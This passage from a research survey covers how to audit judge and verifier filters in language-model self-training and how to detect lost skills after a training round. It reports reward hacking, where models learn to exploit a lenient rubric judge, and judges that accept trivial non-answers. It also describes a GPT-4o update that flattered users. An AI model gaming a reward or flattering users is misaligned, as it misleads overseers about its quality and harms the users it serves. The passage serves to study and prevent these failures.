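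The judge's four false accepts also all came from repeated attempts at a single task. The upper limit on its false-accept rate is 20% if each attempt is counted separately, but about 37% if each task is counted once. The 60 or so wrong answers needed to show a rate below 5% should therefore come from separate tasks.

Wang and Qi also tested whether a weaker verifier leads to worse changes. They reversed a growing share of the reference's verdicts and used the altered verdicts to choose among eight versions of the agent. As σ fell from 1 to about 0, the pass rate of the chosen version fell up to 6.7 points below that of the best choice. The trend was not statistically significant, and a second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend. The test had little chance of finding an effect, because even a random choice would have scored only 6.9 points below the best on average. Wang and Qi estimate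 that a clear answer would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. The code experiments of Zhou, Jiang and colleagues are much better evidence that a filter's precision affects training.

### Checking the labels too

Official labels can be wrong as well. *Veritas* tests benchmark checkers on attempts whose correctness is already known. A checker should accept a reference solution, with or without a harmless extra step, and reject an attempt that does nothing or a solution with one required step missing.

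On τ²-bench, the official checker met these requirements on only 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one nearly correct attempt. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, which was the only check for 23 of them. Wang and Qi used the same kind of database comparison as their reference for airline tasks, so some of the disagreement they attribute to the judge may come from the reference.

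*Veritas* also used an audit to choose edits to its checker-writing system. In each of 32 rounds, the researchers or a model proposed one edit, which they kept only if the resulting checkers agreed better with official labels on validation tasks. These tasks were separate from the ones used to develop the edits. Only four edits passed. Two added general principles for writing checkers, and the other two each changed how the system delivered checkers on a single benchmark. The two general edits passed under an early rule that had no significance test. No edit passed in the last seven rounds, which required a significant improvement and a confirmation run.

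Agreement still varied widely by type of task. The researchers measured it with a version of Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and counted missing verdicts as errors. The score was 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on a set of science tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where the checkers accepted only 45% of reference solutions. Most of the test attempts were constructed, so real ones may be harder to judge. The researchers have not yet used these checkers in a self-improvement loop.

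### How current judges differ by domain

*VerifierBench* (2026) compares how well 19 models write programs that check an agent's work. GPT-6 Astra came first, but no model was close to perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On average, their checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks about tool calls, 40.2% on code, and 27.7% on tasks that required a particular final state. On the final-state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions, but they would have been rated excellent in an audit that measured only false accepts, because they accepted none of the attempts to cheat.

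Small judge models show a similar gap between subjects. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best were 92% to 97% accurate at judging mathematics but 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning, so an audit in mathematics alone would greatly overstate how well it judges other subjects.

Training meant to improve a judge can also make the judge itself regress in one domain. *VERA* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was trained further on general human preferences, with no objective devoted to safety. On RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge picks the best of four answers, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. In the other five categories, it did better than two judges trained by other methods.

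Even within one domain, a judge may detect some kinds of error much better than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted specific errors in answers and tested seven judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5%. But when the error was a missing qualification, Sonnet scored 59.2%, about 11 points below Haiku. A judge with higher overall accuracy could therefore be a worse filter in medicine or law, where a missing qualification can be the most important mistake.

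### Whether judge scores predict gains

A filter's gain, its precision minus the generator's accuracy, predicts improvement well when the filter only selects answers at the time of use. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings of a generator and a judge, without training the generators. In each pairing, the generator kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The measured improvement matched the predicted gain more closely with up to ten attempts than with three. The judge's accuracy predicted the improvement less reliably, because more accurate judges were often more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model family.

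Standard accuracy scores predict training results less well. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and the quality of models trained with it on three benchmarks. On one of them, HelpSteer3, the judges all scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. A measure that also took the judge's stated reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 on the same benchmark.

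Accuracy may also predict training results poorly because it counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified model of reinforcement learning that errors on answers the generator almost never writes have little effect. Some errors can help. If a mediocre answer is common and an excellent one is rare, an accurate reward can make the model settle on the mediocre answer for a long time, and scoring that answer too low can prevent this. When Shang and colleagues weighted errors by the harm they were expected to cause, the scores usually predicted training results better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. Their theory supports auditing a filter on the current generator's answers, since the same error can matter for one generator and not for another.

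A larger judge is not reliably better either. In *QUBRIC* (2026), judges with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a leading commercial model produced similar results when they applied the same rubrics (lists of grading criteria). *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better model than an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's verdicts came from a classifier that read its internal activations, while the larger judge wrote its verdicts as text.

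### Gains that other judges did not confirm

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) audited two judges before training and tracked their errors throughout. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B decided which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not affect training.

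Mahmoud and colleagues regularly checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The table shows how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

| Domain and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
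| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

With GPT-4o mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores leveled off. The initial audit identified the worse judge and the domain where it was weaker, but the average error rate it measured greatly understated how many of the later gains were false.

The usual summary of such an audit can also understate the false-accept rate. Mahmoud and colleagues report "false-positive" rates for GPT-4o mini of 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, but these are percentages of all criteria, not just the unmet ones. If 70% of the science criteria were unmet, the false-accept rate would be about 28%.

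Training with an accurate judge can still make answers worse overall. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding faults. An audit of individual criteria would have missed this problem, so developers should also obtain labels for overall answer quality.

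Each configuration was trained only once, and the panel could be wrong. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), pairs of leading models agreed on only 84% to 91% of criteria for medical answers. Adding more models may help little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped so much. Developers who use a panel for labels should therefore have people check a sample from each domain.

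Rubric training sometimes passes such a test. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a rubric based on expert knowledge improved a model's answers, as scored by two judges from different families that did not see the rubric. The gains were small, about 0.01 on one judge's scale.

### Repeating the audit

In reinforcement learning, a check between full runs may come too late. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading new answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. If that share rises in one domain, developers can stop training before the average score falls.

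Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the model sees only the question. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

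Audits of ordinary answers can miss weaknesses in the filter that the generator has not yet learned to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of "answers" that were just a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Developers can add such answers to the audit, but should report the results separately from the generator's normal false-accept rate.

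A loop that replaces its filter needs a stable way to compare the old one with the new. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has one. In it, agents rewrite their own code while evaluators score the results. The evaluators can change only at checkpoints, when the system tests new ones against the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers. It compares cautious estimates of their accuracy (the lower ends of confidence intervals) and keeps the current evaluator if there is a tie.

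When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score the old one gave. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. In a self-training loop, the equivalent would be to filter old training answers again before reusing them.

The method worked better for writing research papers than for mathematical proofs. With similar amounts of computing, four reviewer models accepted an average of 38.8% of papers from an agent developed this way, compared with 21.8% from one developed with a fixed evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the group's own system, but the advantage remains without it (42.0% against 25.7%). On proofs, the best agent had a higher average score than a hand-built system (4.33 against 4.07 out of 7) but earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%). These are early results from short runs. The system also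 changes the agents' code, not their weights.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set also limits the evaluator to what the known answers can measure. The set can show that one filter is better than another on the same examples, but the current generator may make different and less obvious errors. A loop therefore needs both a fixed labeled set, to compare filters, and a fresh labeled sample from each domain in every round, to measure how many of the generator's current errors the filter accepts.

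## Detecting a lost skill after a round

A filter audit tests the training data before a round. Developers also need to test the model afterwards, because it can lose a skill even if the filter made few mistakes. Comparing accuracy before and after the round is not enough, because a model that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others has the same accuracy.

### Counting the answers that change

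In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question. They counted the answers that changed from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains) on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, for almost 30 combinations of model and training.

Some changes on a multiple-choice test are only luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k choices. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it truly knows is

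(ka − 1) / (k − 1)

With four choices and an accuracy of 80%, the model knows 73% of the answers and guesses another 7% correctly. Some of those lucky guesses will turn wrong in the next test even if the model has lost no knowledge. If a₀ is the accuracy before training and a₁ the accuracy afterwards, the expected share of such changes is

(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

For a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the correction for chance is 2% of all answers in each direction. If 15% of all answers turned wrong and 5% turned right, the corrected figures are a loss of 13% and a gain of 3%. The net loss is still 10 points because chance changes are equally common in both directions.

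The correction misses another source of noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that knows an answer only weakly may give it in one run and not in another. Developers can estimate this noise by running the old model twice and counting the answers that change.

The table shows corrected losses and gains, as percentages of questions, for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

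| Model | Training | All questions | Mathematics | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Further pretraining on code | −7.6, +6.2 | −7.4, +3.2 | −10.9, +10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Instruction tuning | −10.8, +11.4 | −7.3, +19.3 | −25.3, +3.9 |
| R1 Distill Llama | Reasoning, from a base model | −9.3, +15.4 | −3.3, +35.0 | −29.0, +2.8 |
| s1.1 | Reasoning, small dataset, from a chat model | −7.7, +9.1 | −6.6, +11.5 | −12.1, +5.7 |
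| OpenThinker3 | Reasoning, large mixed dataset, from a chat model | −8.4, +9.7 | −4.1, +14.7 | −16.4, +4.0 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | Reasoning, large code dataset, from a chat model | −17.7, +6.7 | −16.6, +10.4 | −21.8, +5.1 |

Instruction tuning left Llama 3.1's overall score almost unchanged, but the model gained 12 points in mathematics and lost 21 in culture. The culture category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Training a base model to reason brought the largest gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally lost less, and reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had similar effects.

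OpenThinker3 and the Nemotron model started from the same chat model, but the one trained only on code lost about twice as much as the other. Part of its loss came from answer format, because it sometimes put its answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter. Most of these models learned mainly from web text or other models' answers, so the figures do not predict how much a model would lose in a self-training loop.

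### A paired test

Suppose a domain has 500 held-out problems, and after a round 40 answers have turned wrong and 25 have turned right. The net loss is 15 answers, or 3 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the 435 problems whose result did not change. It asks whether the 65 changes split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If b answers turned wrong and c turned right,

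z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 15 / √65 = 1.86

The p-value is about 0.06, so the evidence for a loss is suggestive but falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Treating the two scores as independent would discard much of the information and, at an accuracy of around 70%, give a z of only about 1.0.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version that tests only for losses. It gives a p-value of about 0.04 in this example. Developers should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

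Testing many domains requires stronger evidence in each. With 20 independent domains, none of them changed and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 and raises the required z to 3.02. If 8% of answers turn wrong and 5% turn right, as in the example, the number of problems needed is

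N = 3.02² × 0.13 / 0.03² ≈ 1,320

At that size, about 106 answers would change from right to wrong and 66 from wrong to right. But these counts vary by chance, so a true loss of 3 points would exceed the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,150 problems per domain, or 43,000 for all 20 domains.

Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the domains into one decision. Pooling all the changes works well when a model gets slightly worse at everything, but it would miss a loss in one domain offset by gains in others. Their "max drop" test suits that case better. It takes the domain with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how strong that evidence would look if no domain had changed. Fisher's method, which combines the domains' p-values, lies between the two in sensitivity.

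Fixed cutoffs are less reliable. Kübler and colleagues studied models that had been compressed to run faster, not models after a round of training, but the problem is the same. A rule that flags drops of more than 2 points missed a 0.79-point loss on about 25,000 questions, even though the pooled p-value was 0.00002. A rule that flags a model when at least 5% of its answers change would have rejected one whose accuracy had not fallen. Rerunning an unchanged model altered 1.3% of the results because of rounding errors, and changes to the hardware or software altered up to 2.8%.

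### False alarms and reused problems

A false alarm can make developers discard a useful round or replace a filter that works. A missed loss is also harmful, because the weakened model generates the training data for the next round. The threshold for flagging a loss should therefore depend on what developers will do in response. A p-value of 0.05 may justify collecting more test results, but reverting a whole round requires stronger evidence.

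A two-step test reduces the number of problems needed. Developers test every domain at the 5% level, then use new problems to retest the domains that fail. A domain that has not changed has a 5% chance of failing each test and a 0.25% chance of failing both, which matches the Bonferroni threshold for 20 domains. On average, one of 20 unchanged domains would need the second test. A real loss must also show up in both tests, so neither test can use a very small set of problems.

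The second set has to be new because a held-out set gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to make choices. Suppose they pick the best of ten equally good models using the same 500 problems, and any two models differ on 65 of them. The winner's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, enough to hide more than half of a 3-point loss. Repeating the selection every round adds to the bias, even if no test problem enters the training data. Developers can keep one set for everyday decisions and a sealed one for confirming important results, and replace the sealed set after a few uses.

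### What accuracy can miss

Developers should also compare pass@k at large k, because a test with only a few attempts per problem would not have detected the loss of coverage in Strozzi's model. The paired test also works here if a problem counts as solved when any of its k attempts is correct.

Answer length can help explain why a score changed. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model trained with reinforcement learning in successive stages, reports that training on automatically checked tasks often shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at math. In chat, developers should instead watch for longer answers, because judges tend to favor them.

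A change in output format can look like a lost skill. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, one after another. In each stage, the model wrote answers and learned from an expert model's word probabilities. After the mathematics stage, the model's score on MuSR, a reasoning test that includes murder mysteries, fell from 46.7% to 35.6%. Most of this loss occurred because the model had begun to put its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, while the scoring program read only a line containing "answer:".

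The same habit exaggerated a gain on Big-Bench Hard. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.2% during the mathematics stage, but the earlier model scored 61.2% when Qiu also accepted answers in the format it had learned from the logic prompts, so about 7 of the 9 points were due to format. Developers can avoid both mistakes by scoring the old and new models with a program that accepts every reasonable format. They should still report a separate score for following the requested format, because users may need that skill.

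The tests also have to include domains that the training prompts leave out. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems, then tested it on instruction following, chat and exam questions. Fine-tuning on successful programs written by a "self-teacher", the same model with additional feedback in its prompt, caused more forgetting and improved coding less than training on the model's own current attempts.

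### Finding the cause by retraining

Once a second test has confirmed a loss, developers can look for its cause by going back to the model from before the round and training it in two separate runs. One run leaves out the affected domain's data, and the other keeps the domain but replaces the filter's decisions with true labels.

| Without the domain's data | With true labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
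| Loss disappears | Loss disappears | The filter selected harmful answers in this domain |
| Loss remains | Loss disappears | Training on other domains weakened the skill, and the filter supplied too little good data to protect it |
| Loss disappears | Loss remains | Training on this domain caused narrowing or overfitting, even with correct answers |
| Loss remains | Loss remains | Training on other domains, or the training method itself, caused the loss |

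Both runs should use the same examples from other domains and make the same number of passes through them. The run with true labels should also use the same prompts as the other run, though developers may need to sample more answers if few of the original ones are correct. Reinforcement learning is harder to test this way because the model keeps writing new answers, and each one needs a true label. An answer key can supply these labels in mathematics, but people would have to grade thousands of essays.

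A single pair of runs may mislead because scores vary when the same version is retrained. When Qiu trained four versions of the model twice each, the average over 14 benchmarks differed by 0.06 to 0.75 points between the two runs. The score in a single domain usually varies more than the average. McNemar's test shows whether one model is worse than another, but only repeated training can show whether the filter tends to cause that loss.

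Few published studies make the full comparison. Lin and Qi and colleagues used true labels but did not remove a domain. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports results with and without simpler software-repair tasks in the fine-tuning data. Adding them raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in one attempt from 48.9% to 49.9%, and in four attempts from 62.8% to 65.2%. This supports keeping the data, but the comparison measured a gain in a related skill and used no true labels to check the filter.

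Training on one domain at a time makes it easier to look for a lost skill, because developers can test the model after every stage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's earlier report, described this kind of staged reinforcement learning as resistant to catastrophic forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* makes the weaker claim that a good order of stages greatly reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. For instance, training on strict instruction following could lower human preference scores, and training on human preferences could somewhat weaken instruction following.

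A later training stage can also show that a skill was never fully lost. In Qiu's experiment without protection against forgetting, safety training lowered the average on nine logic, mathematics and code benchmarks from 49.1% to 39.5%. Training on instruction following then raised it to 45.5%, although that stage was not meant to teach those subjects. Much of the ability must still have been in the model, and the format of its answers or its willingness to answer may have changed.

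### Three cases from released models

Companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to apply these tests. OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward signal affected a released model. It has also acknowledged a third weakness, but without explaining how it scored the skill involved.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

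The update generally scored well on internal evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company said it would add one that did.

The user trial may have shared the new reward's bias. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if people rated agreeable answers higher, both training and testing would have favored them. Similarly, in the loop of Rajput and colleagues, the same verifier selected the answers and estimated the remaining errors. Wrong selection is therefore a plausible explanation, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It did not disclose the weights of the reward signals, define the main signal, or report a training run without the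 new ratings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the reward signal much better, although the problem was an odd habit rather than a lost skill. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of the word. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the answers that contained them.

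The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI found many examples of it in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers become training data and make the habit more common. A filter for one domain can change the model's behavior in others, so testing only that domain would miss those changes.

Much less is known about GPT-5.2's writing. OpenAI launched the model in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported strong results in coding, mathematics and professional tasks. At a developer event in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company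 had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had limited capacity for everything else.

Altman's explanation concerns priorities, not the scoring signal. It is consistent with any of three causes: a shortage of writing data, a judge that gave dense prose higher scores, or too little effort to improve writing at all. The comparison was also with GPT-4.5, a separate model released in February 2025, so it does not show that a particular round of training made the writing worse. Showing that would require scores from just before and after the round.

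### Reverting, replaying and excluding

Reverting to the previous model removes any loss from the latest round, whatever its cause, but gives up the round's gains. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions to limit the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. Reverting works only if developers notice the problem while they still have a clean version. OpenAI removed the reward that favored mentions of goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

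Averaging the weights of the old and new models might keep some of the gains, but the evidence is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce losses and sometimes made the model repeat itself without answering. In Qiu's experiment, one way of merging five expert models beat every trained version by more than 3 points. Those experts all came from the same starting model and their weights had changed very little, which makes merging unusually easy. When Qiu merged them one stage at a time, the merged model gave safe answers to only 19.6% of the prompts on a test of harmful requests.

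The evidence for mixing in earlier material is stronger. Qiu's model scored 6.2 points lower on the 14-benchmark average after training on the five domains in sequence than after training on them together. The table shows how much of that difference each remedy recovered.

| Remedy | Points recovered |
|---|---|
| Seven training steps on earlier prompts per stage, shared among the domains | 3.8 |
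| Seven steps per earlier domain in each stage | 5.8 |
| A final stage that learns from the saved model of every stage | 5.9 |

The first two remedies used the model from the previous stage as a teacher, so they needed no answer key or older copies. A fixed amount of practice per domain worked better than a shared amount, but its cost rises quickly. With b steps per earlier domain and K stages, it adds

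b × K(K − 1) / 2

steps in total. That is 70 for five stages and 315 for ten. It also lowered the score in the newest domain compared with the shared amount.

Larger models go through similar recovery stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage in which earlier versions of the model teach it the skills that later training has weakened. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the teacher for mathematics was the model from before any reinforcement learning. Learning from it raised the score on AIME 2025 from 89.9% to 92.0%, the teacher's level, within 30 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

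Replay is mainly a remedy for forgetting. Examples replayed from an earlier model contain that model's errors, so they cannot repair a skill that a bad filter had already damaged when the model produced them. If the filter keeps accepting wrong answers in that domain, the replayed examples only reduce the share of wrong answers in the training data.

The evidence for excluding a badly filtered domain from training is indirect. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong programs do more damage than missing ones, which supports exclusion, but Qiu's results without replay confirm the risk of forgetting. Developers could guard against both problems by excluding the filtered answers and replaying older, trusted examples from the same domain. They should still test that combination against ordinary training, because the trusted examples may be too few or too easy to protect the skill.
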